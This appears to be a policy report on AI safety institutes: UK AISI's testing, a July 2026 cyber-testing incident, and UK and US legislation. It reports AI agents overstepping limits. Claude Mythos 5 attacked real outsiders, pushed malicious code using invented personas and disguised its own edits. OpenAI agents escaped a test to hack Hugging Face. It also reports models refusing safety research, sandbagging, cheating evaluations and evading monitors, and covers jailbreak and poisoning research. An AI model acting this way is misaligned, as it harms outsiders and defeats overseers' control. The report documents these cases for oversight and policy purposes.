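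Sharing software makes two testers' results easier to compare, but one tester may have a month with a helpful-only model while the other has a week with the public version. Published tests also lose their value if the questions end up in a model's training data. The institute keeps its own chemistry and biology questions private, with more than 280 in each set.

### Research beyond testing

In some of its research, the institute looks for ways to defeat safeguards before criminals find them. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that produces "universal jailbreaks" even against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks get past a model's refusals on many different requests. The institute also studies defences. In October it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, although further training might restore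 that knowledge. Its earlier research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that attackers could corrupt a model through its training data more easily than experts had believed.

Alignment research studies whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, called tests for this "still nascent", because they must establish what a model will do, not just what it can do. In one test, the institute placed four frontier models in the role of coding assistants inside an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. It confirmed no sabotage, but two of the Claude models often refused to help with the research, which could slow it down even if the models had no hidden intent.

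In related work, the institute assumes that models may misbehave and studies how to catch them. In July 2026 it described its attempts to get past the monitors that AI companies use internally. It has also compared ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests.

The institute also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project announced 60 grants in February 2026, when new partners brought the total funding to £27 million. An earlier programme made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each for work on protecting society from AI's wider effects. If developers stopped sharing unreleased models, the institute could continue its grants and its work on open-weight models, but not its research on companies' internal monitors.

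### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent meant to attack a simulated network had been acting against real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, found that the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert.

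The exercise tested seven models across 122 runs. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside their task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

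In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, more because people were alert than because of any technical barrier.

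The institute's choices had made this possible. It had given the agents open internet access to match an attacker's resources, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the agents' full abilities. Both were common practice among evaluators. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. An error in the instructions also led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

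Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, so the investigators asked whether it had made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this in October using simulations with no access to the real internet. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. With 16 added, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

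Mythos 5 gave many bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real, and every clearly invalid one supported the conclusion that let it continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that its training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information to confirm this. Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October, the same day as the institute's.

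The problem affected more than one model. The British institute ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Another evaluator's tests also had a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a configuration error in tests built by an outside partner connected Claude models to the real internet after the testers had told them they had no connection.

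### What evaluators owe other people

A tester who removes a model's safeguards puts people who never agreed to take part at risk, so the first duty is containment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Evaluators should also watch the runs live, because searching the records afterwards is slow and can miss things. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four cases, and the company later widened the search to about 481 million.

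They also need to check that a task has a permitted solution, and to review old risk decisions as models improve. The institute admitted that it had once judged open internet access acceptable and had not reconsidered that decision soon enough. If something goes wrong, the people affected should hear about it, and someone outside the organisation should review what happened.

The UK institute met several of these duties after the event. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, contacted others affected, published its findings and arranged a review by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It also paused its most dangerous cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most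 of its work.

All of this followed from the institute's own commitments. Most proposed statutes concern what developers must give testers, but the incident is a good reason to give testers duties too. A law that gave an institute compulsory access to unreleased models could also require live monitoring, prompt incident reporting and an outside audit. Developers would then have more reason to trust the institute with their models.

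UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute tested the model for the same behaviour before its release. The tests ran entirely in simulation, so they put nobody outside at risk. But in 89% of the runs, the model's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. The model may behave differently when it believes the consequences are real, so the 32% figure is hard to interpret.

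### What a test can establish

When a model completes a dangerous task, testers know it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Testers can also make statistical predictions about similar tasks. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions should get about 60% of new questions drawn from the same set. How well it would do against a real company's network is much less certain.

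A model's failure to complete a task proves far less than a success. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have used poor prompts, too little computing power or the wrong kind of task. The model may also have underperformed on purpose. By late 2025 the UK institute had found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. The institute thinks the science of testing is not yet developed enough for its tests to certify a model as safe.

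High scores can also mislead. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it never used, so someone has to read the record of the test before treating a high score as a warning.

Tests of behaviour are also hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often but suspected a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better behaved or better at recognising tests. A government that saw only the falling attack rates would conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

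A broader criticism is that institutes test models outside the settings in which people use them. The harm a model does depends on who is using it, what it is connected to and what other protections are in place. A chatbot that performs well in a laboratory may still give dangerous advice to a frightened patient. The Ada Lovelace Institute has similarly questioned whether tests can establish that a model is safe in practice. The UK institute acknowledges that its automated tests do not mirror real use.

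The best argument for central testing is that some dangers exist wherever a model is used. If a model can plan a serious cyber-attack, that ability is present in every product built on it, and the thousands of small companies using the model have neither the expertise nor the access to check. One central test can find the problem for all of them. By observing what people do with the model, human studies also supply some of the context that such tests miss. The argument is convincing for misuse by attackers, but much weaker for questions such as whether a model is reliable enough for a hospital, which someone has to test in the hospital.

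Pre-release testing also does not cover the period when only the developer is using the model. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself. A model that reaches the institute three weeks before launch may already have been writing code inside the company for months. The institute wants to work with the industry on better practices for that period and is not asking for the power to impose them.

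## The United Kingdom: a promised statute not yet passed

Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that build frontier models, and in January 2025 its government promised to make the UK institute a statutory body. By early December 2026 it had done neither. Keir Starmer, the prime minister who endorsed both promises, had left office, and his successor had abolished the department that was supposed to carry them out. The business secretary was arguing that compulsory testing would do Britain more harm than good.

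### Two promises, 2024 to 2025

Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 that governments could test their models before release, but some did not keep to the agreement. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused.

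Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes this pledge and argues that the government should now deliver it. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a bill would turn the voluntary testing commitments into legal obligations and make the institute an arm's-length body. Only the legal obligations would have stopped developers from refusing a test.

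The commitment became firmer in January 2025, when the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) said that ministers intended "to establish AISI as a statutory body". It also committed the technology department to consult in spring 2025 on a law covering critical risks from the next generation of the most powerful models. Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, had recommended only that ministers keep supporting the institute and expand its research. Ministers added the proposal for a statute but did not say what powers it would contain.

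No bill had appeared by the end of spring. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the technology department that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators. Under that approach, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in lending. Clark's answer did not mention the institute.

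That October, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. In a reply also titled *AI Security Institute*, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), described the institute's research and again pointed to existing regulators.

Neither minister withdrew or repeated the January promise. Their answers also did not address the manifesto's concern, which was a few companies whose models might be dangerous in any setting. A policy for "most AI systems" need not cover those models. A regulator that supervises hospitals or banks is poorly equipped to find out whether a general-purpose model can help someone attack a power grid.

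By the end of 2025, ministers were talking mainly about growth. When MPs debated AI safety that December, the minister began the reply with new AI growth zones and more computing power for British researchers, as Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025) records.

### Compulsory testing lapses

Starmer's government did some work on compulsory testing before release, but the Guardian reported in September 2026 that this work had lapsed. Ministers had never introduced a bill, so they could drop the idea without a vote or an announcement.

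Voluntary access had been working fairly well, which made a law look less urgent. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. But Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also records another speaker's reply, which raised an American demand made to Anthropic with less than 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic's willingness to give access was of limited use if its own government could overrule it that quickly.

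The change of prime minister probably mattered too. Shortly before Andy Burnham took over, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team was not ignoring AI but did not see it as a priority in itself. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected the new prime minister to struggle to balance domestic reform against a worsening international situation. During such a transition, the government could easily neglect a half-finished policy on testing foreign companies' models.

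In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister about the incident and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering new legal requirements.

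### The institute after the 2026 reorganisation

Burnham took office in the week of 20 July 2026, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided up its responsibilities. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took on science. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet and holds a post in both that department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The culture department has "digital" in its name again and works with Narayan on technology's social harms.

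Official announcements about the institute now come mainly from the Cabinet Office, which suggests the institute has moved there. At the end of November, however, the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

Parliament did not have to approve the move. A statute would probably not have prevented it, because British acts usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", which in law means any Secretary of State, and ministers can transfer functions between departments by order. But a statutory institute would have kept its duties after the move. Without a statute, the institute depends on its new ministers wanting the same things from it as the old ones did.

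The institute's work seems to have continued so far under the new government. The July cyber test went wrong within days of the change of government, and the institute still investigated it and published its findings. In October the AI minister told MPs that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan's statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), added that ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to keep the institute's early access.

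Parliament has had more difficulty getting access to the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet the institute's staff and got no confirmation until September, when the committee wrote to complain. An act could require the institute to report to Parliament every year, which would make it harder for its director to delay responding to such a request.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the institute's directors, and Jade Leung is its vice-chair. The directors can address the prime minister directly. Their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. This prominence is unusual for a unit of officials, but the government controls it, because no statute gives the directors a right to publish advice that a prime minister would rather keep private.

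The institute also depends on ministers for its money. In its 2025 response, the government promised to settle the institute's funding through spending reviews. The most recent public figure is £80 million a year, which the head of MI6 cited in December. In June, the government told the Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI capabilities, £500 million of it directly in companies and £1.1 billion in a hardware plan. That is 20 times the institute's annual budget, although the larger sum is presumably spread over several years.

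The new government has also created an AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, which reports directly to Burnham. Leung advises the taskforce on security. The institute therefore has more influence at the centre of government than it did under Starmer, but its legal protection has not increased.

### The cyber bill as a partial substitute

On 12 October 2026, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The Cabinet Office said ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and protects services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. It did not announce a frontier AI bill. A week later, ministers tabled the amendment on inspecting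 and testing AI systems.

The amendment reaches developers through their customers. If an electricity company uses an AI model to help run its network, the government could treat the model's developer, wherever it is based, as a critical supplier and use the new powers on it. Smith reports that a developer that did not comply could face sanctions.

This suits a model already in use much better than one awaiting release, because an unreleased model normally has no customers. The government might reach a new model through a developer it already supervised because of an older one, but that depends on details that ministers have put off. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. The bill was still going through Parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules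 raise communications challenges* (2026).

Narayan defended the government's wider approach by citing the history of factory inspection. Early laws against child labour achieved little, he argued, because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate with just four inspectors. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he concluded that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. That is right, but the example also counts against the government, because an act of Parliament created those inspectors and gave them the right to enter a mill without the owner's agreement. The UK institute has no such right, although it has far more expertise than the inspectors had.

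### "Guardrails for growth"

*Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, makes the most detailed British case for legislation. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, are Labour MPs, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the institute and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It agreed its report four weeks later, which is fast for such a technical subject, though it also drew on evidence from an earlier inquiry into AI and the workforce.

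The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The right-hand column below explains what each gap means in practice.

| Gap | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | No law sets out how dangerous a model must be before someone has to act |
| Statutory powers for model access | The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees |
| Independent verification of safety claims | A developer need not let anyone outside check its claims |
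| Controls on internal use, training and containment | A company can use a powerful model internally before any outsider sees it |
| Safety evidence before release | A developer need not show that a model is safe before launching it |
| Mandatory incident reporting | The government may learn of an escaped agent from the news |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers can ask a company to delay a release but cannot order it to |
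| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it |
| Liability and redress | A person harmed by a model may struggle to establish who should pay |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees may risk their careers by reporting a danger |

The committee wants legal powers over model access because voluntary cooperation is not guaranteed. But it also says that cooperation and skilled staff make the institute's work possible, and that both need protecting. This helps to explain why it would have a separate regulator enforce the rules while the institute does the testing.

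Legal access would achieve little if the other gaps remained. The institute might use a new power to obtain a model and find that it can plan a serious cyber-attack. If ministers have no power to halt deployment, the company could release the model anyway. If they have that power but no law defines an acceptable risk, the company can argue in court that their decision to halt deployment was arbitrary.

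The committee does not think any single law could close all ten gaps. It suggests that five approaches may be needed together: targeted regulation of known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together.

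The general duty is the most interesting of these because it deals with rules going out of date. British employers already have a broad duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, so the law does not have to list every dangerous machine. A similar duty on AI developers would not need a computing threshold that Parliament had to keep revising. But nobody would know exactly what the duty required until a regulator issued guidance or a court decided a case, and by then a harmful model might have been public for years.

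The committee concedes that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. It is particularly worried about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. Partly for this reason, it is also gathering evidence on a global convention, which it hopes Britain can pursue through its 2027 G20 presidency.

### Reynolds's objection

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law on compulsory testing in a BBC interview on 6 December, 18 days after the committee's report appeared. Earlier that week, the head of MI6 had called for testing before release to become the norm. Burnham had recently told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point.

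Reynolds argued that a British law would not work. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. He said the AI race was largely between the United States and China, and no single country could regulate it alone. He also argued that a law could make things worse, because Britain might lose access to frontier models. Constantin reports Reynolds's view that a country whose rules apply to no companies is no better off than one that has the companies but no rules.

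The two arguments are consistent if developers would rather leave Britain than obey, because Britain would then have a law that bound nobody and would lack the models. Both arguments are much weaker if developers would stay. Reynolds offered no evidence in the interview that any company had threatened to leave.

Reynolds's position is also in some tension with the government's own cyber bill, which would let ministers require some foreign developers to test their models. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the bill concerns suppliers to essential services and lets ministers decide when to act, while he was rejecting a standing duty to submit every frontier model for independent testing before release. But if merely having legal powers drives developers away, the cyber bill should do so too.

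The best argument on Reynolds's side is that either a delay in getting new models or a complete withdrawal could leave Britain more exposed to cyberattacks. Government pilots used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. In October someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used in 70% of websites. If a new model reached Britain a month late, criminals abroad could use it against British systems while British defenders were still waiting for it.

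### What a developer would lose by leaving

Britain is a small part of the world economy but a fairly large market for AI. In January 2025 Starmer called it the third largest AI market in the world. Ministers may have chosen a flattering measure, but they cannot easily use it to attract investment and then act as if companies would abandon the British market over a testing requirement.

As a rough calculation, suppose a developer earns £1 billion a year from British customers, releases four major models a year and must wait three weeks each time for testing. Even if it earned nothing in Britain during those 12 weeks, it would lose about £230 million. Its actual loss would be far smaller, because customers would keep paying for the previous model. If it left Britain, it would lose the full £1 billion every year and its customers would go to rivals, so on sales alone it would wait.

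Companies also have staff and offices in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Google could hardly escape British law by withdrawing a chatbot from the country. Developers also benefit from the institute's work, for example when it finds vulnerabilities before criminals do.

Experience elsewhere suggests that companies usually adapt. Narayan claimed in an October speech that British ministers had stood up to "the richest man in the world", apparently Elon Musk, and that their position had prevailed in practice. This is an example of a foreign technology company giving way to Britain and staying in the market, though Narayan is an interested party and a dispute about one product's behaviour is easier to settle than one about access to unreleased models. The research on release delays that Smith cites also suggests that companies adapt, since nearly nine in ten releases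 reached the EU on time despite its much stricter AI law.

Some developers have less reason to stay. A company with few British customers loses little by withdrawing, and the developer of an open-weight model may not need the British market, since people can download the model from abroad. A large developer might also resist to avoid setting a precedent. Three weeks of testing in one country is a short delay, but if 20 countries each required three weeks, one after another, testing would take more than a year. A developer might also refuse because its own government had told it not to cooperate, rather than for commercial reasons.

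The most likely downside for Britain is therefore that some companies would launch there later. Similarly, foreign drug companies accept the need for British approval because they want British sales, but some apply in larger markets first.

### Losing early access

According to a Guardian report that Constantin relays, officials have a more specific fear than Reynolds's, which is that creating a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American models. This may seem odd, since a compulsory testing law would be meant to guarantee that access.

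The fear makes sense because the institute relies on help that a law could not easily specify, such as regular conversations with a company's evaluators. A developer that resented a new law could do only the legal minimum, for example by handing over the public version of a model on the last permitted day and having its lawyers answer the institute's questions. The institute would then have a right of access to every model, but it would lose much of what it used to learn from cooperative companies.

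Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A well-drafted act could help by setting a minimum level of access and leaving developers free to offer more. For example, it could specify the model version and the number of days, and let staff on both sides arrange the rest. Companies would still have a reason to cooperate beyond the minimum, because they would want the institute to find problems before the regulator did.

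### What supporters of compulsory testing reply

Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The law would then regulate the sale of models rather than their training. Britain cannot control how an American company trains a model in Texas, but it can decide what the company must do before selling that model to a British hospital. This argument is convincing for commercial products, but not for open-weight models.

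Supporters can also point out that Britain has already lost access without passing a law. Some developers withheld models from the institute in 2024. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, and according to Manthorpe this alarmed AI specialists in other countries. The White House's request to developers followed that autumn. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute's whole way of working, which centres on early access, has been under threat.

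These episodes show that a hands-off approach to developers does not guarantee access, but not that a law would have helped. A British order could not have overridden the American government's wishes, and it might have turned a short interruption into a longer dispute. The 2024 refusals are better evidence for a law, because those companies were apparently making their own choice, which a legal duty could have changed.

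Ritchie makes a different argument, that the danger is no longer hypothetical. In 2024 the case for regulation rested on what models might one day do. By 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown security vulnerabilities, and the Chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event. The institute's latest results support Ritchie. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. But greater danger also strengthens the other side of the dispute, because the more capable a model is, the more British defenders need access to it.

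Parliament could reduce the risk Reynolds describes and still pass a law. An act could let government cyber teams and operators of essential services use a model while the institute was testing it, so that defenders would not have to wait for the public launch. Parliament could also pass the testing power now and let ministers bring it into force later, once other countries had adopted similar rules. British acts often let ministers choose when a power takes effect, but a minister who dislikes this one may never bring it into force.

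In January 2025 the government also intended to make the institute a statutory body, but ministers have dropped that promise and no longer mention it. None of these arguments about access explains why, because an act could make the institute statutory without imposing any duty on a foreign company. By convention, ministers should reply to the committee within two months of its report, so by mid-January 2027.

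## The United States: bills to write the federal centre into law

In the United States, the push to write the federal AI centre into law has come from Congress, whereas in Britain ministers promised their institute a statute and then dropped the idea. Members of both parties have drafted bills, and in June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved one of them. By early December Congress had enacted none, and the White House was taking over more of the decisions about testing.

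### What the centre rests on now

The Commerce Department set up the centre in 2023 by its own decision, and the Commerce Secretary changed its name and tasks in 2025 in the same way. NIST, which houses the centre, does have a statute, and one section of it already covers work on AI standards. The centre has no powers of its own and operates under NIST's general powers. No law requires NIST to have such a centre, to test any model or to appoint a director for the centre.

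Congress has funded the centre without authorising it in statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that lawmakers appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026. The appropriation sets no minimum, so the department could spend less. The centre also needs a new appropriation every year.

Congress funds many other programmes that lack a current authorisation, and it can keep doing so for years if nobody objects.

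### Three bills compared

Three proposals from 2026 would write the centre into law. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Both House proposals come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in early June. It covers subjects ranging from AI lessons in schools to data-centre cooling, and only part of it concerns the centre. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) followed two weeks later and deals only with the centre.

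| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 17, mostly voluntary guidance, tools and test methods | Eight, mostly security and the evaluation of frontier systems | 27, including all 17 in the Senate bill and oversight of private auditors |
| Funding | No sum in the section on the centre | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
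| Director | No separate director; the head of NIST is responsible | Commerce Secretary appoints, acting through an under secretary | Commerce Secretary appoints |
| Role in testing | Assesses systems using public or volunteered information | Tests under voluntary agreements, including classified tests | Evaluates American and foreign systems; licenses private auditors |
| International duties | Must coordinate with counterpart institutions and allies | May share information and exchange staff with similar bodies, except in adversary countries | Must coordinate with counterparts and on US participation in international forums |
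| Compulsion | None | None, and an express ban on regulating | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and hire a licensed auditor |
| End date | None in the section on the centre | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

None of the three bills would let the centre require developers to provide a model. Even under the Great American AI Act, the centre's own assessments would depend on what developers volunteer or publish and on auditors' reports.

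The Future of AI Innovation Act treats the centre mainly as a standards body. The centre's stated mission is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, and its functions include labelling synthetic content, studying hardware supply chains and keeping a list of occupations that need AI training. A body with $10 million a year could spend most of its time on these tasks and seldom test a frontier model. The AI Security and Innovation Act is narrower and closer to what the centre does now. It would put the voluntary testing agreements into law and list cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks to test for.

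The AI Security and Innovation Act also handles definitions better. The Great American AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and fixed thresholds of this kind go out of date quickly. The AI Security and Innovation Act instead gives the centre's director 180 days to define a "covered frontier system" by its capabilities, and lets the director update the definition. Giving the director this discretion is safe enough in a bill that imposes no duties on anyone, but it would be much more contentious if the definition decided which companies had to submit to testing.

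A statute would also set the centre's name in law. The Senate bill and the Great American AI Act both use Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the centre's name when their sponsors drafted them, while the AI Security and Innovation Act would change it to Center for AI Security and Innovation. A more useful change is that none of the three bills lists the task of resisting burdensome regulation abroad, which Lutnick added in 2025, though none forbids it. The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the director take any other action necessary for the centre's broad aims, which include American leadership in AI, so a willing director could use it to justify a good deal of lobbying against such regulation.

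### What happens to a developer's secrets

All three bills exempt what developers hand over from freedom of information requests. They differ on who else in government may use it.

Under the Senate bill, only the company and the centre could see a company's confidential material. Read literally, this would stop the centre from sharing the details with the intelligence agencies or the British institute. Excluding the intelligence agencies is strange, because the centre examines how AI could help someone make a weapon. The centre could pass on only aggregated information that did not identify the company.

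The two House texts bar any federal, state or local government from using the information to regulate the company's related activities, but they have no such limit on access. The purpose is to reassure developers that volunteering a model for testing will not lead to a penalty. If a company gave the centre evidence that its new model can help an amateur produce a pathogen, the centre could tell other agencies, but none of them could base a restriction on that evidence. They would have to establish the same fact some other way. It is unclear from the wording whether the protection also covers results that the centre produces itself from a model the company supplied, though a developer's lawyers would argue that it does.

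### Money and staff

The House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, despite some disagreement about how large the centre should be. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favoured more money but did not want the sum to endanger the bill later.

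Twenty million dollars would double the present budget, and one hundred million would bring it roughly level with Britain's. Legislators put off the argument over funding in June, but whichever figure they chose, they would have it again when they wrote the spending bills.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary hire technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, but it caps these hires at 15. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. Fifteen specialists could run some good evaluations, but probably not on several models at once, as they would need to in a month with three big releases.

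The Great American AI Act has no such cap and would also let the centre raise income from fees. The centre's director could charge large developers and the auditors it licensed up to the cost of the work. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, which the director could spend from without a further vote in Congress. The fees may be worth more to the centre than the larger authorisation, because Congress might never appropriate the authorised sum.

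### Independent verification organizations

The Great American AI Act's main innovation is the independent verification organization, or IVO, a private body with a government licence to audit AI developers. The centre's director would issue the licences. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests and methods. The director would have to find every element of the plan adequate.

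The audits would apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that had trained a model above the computing threshold and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. Each would have to hire an IVO within a year of enactment and be audited every six months after that. The IVO would have a right to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it saw.

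The report would go to the centre's director. It would cover whether the developer had followed its published safety framework and whether that framework was good enough, and it would recommend corrections. The developer would then have 30 days to report on its response, along with the IVO's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. The director could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident, and refer violations to the Attorney General.

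This would make the centre a regulator in several respects. It would write binding rules, grant and revoke licences, collect fees and start enforcement cases. But the developer would choose and pay a private firm to examine it. Companies hire financial auditors in much the same way, and accounting scandals have shown that auditors can go easy on a client they want to keep. To counter this, the draft includes rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing the licence.

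The licence rules also had a flaw. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under a broad reading, an auditor could lose its licence even if it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its warning. A later version of the scheme, in the FRONTIER Act, protects an auditor that identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections.

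The standard that auditors would apply is a harder problem. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The draft accepts mitigation if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. An auditor would therefore have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a mass poisoning. There is no agreed method for estimating either the benefits or the risk, and a developer with an optimistic enough forecast of benefits could justify a lot of risk.

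The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI, arguing that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The draft has the same problem. Developing those methods might be the centre's most valuable contribution to such a scheme, and the draft gives it that work alongside licensing.

Doing both jobs could make developers less willing to volunteer unreleased models. The confidentiality clause is meant to reassure them, but it could also hinder enforcement. A developer might claim that its reports to the director about an audit were protected information, which no government could use to regulate it.

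The section on the centre would expire three years after enactment. Developers would have the first year to hire an auditor, so Congress would have to renew the centre after about two years of audits or leave the IVOs with nobody to license them.

### The FRONTIER Act takes the licensing away

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part of their draft as a separate bill on 23 July, with four other members from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the IVOs but gives the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the whole scheme without mentioning the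 centre.

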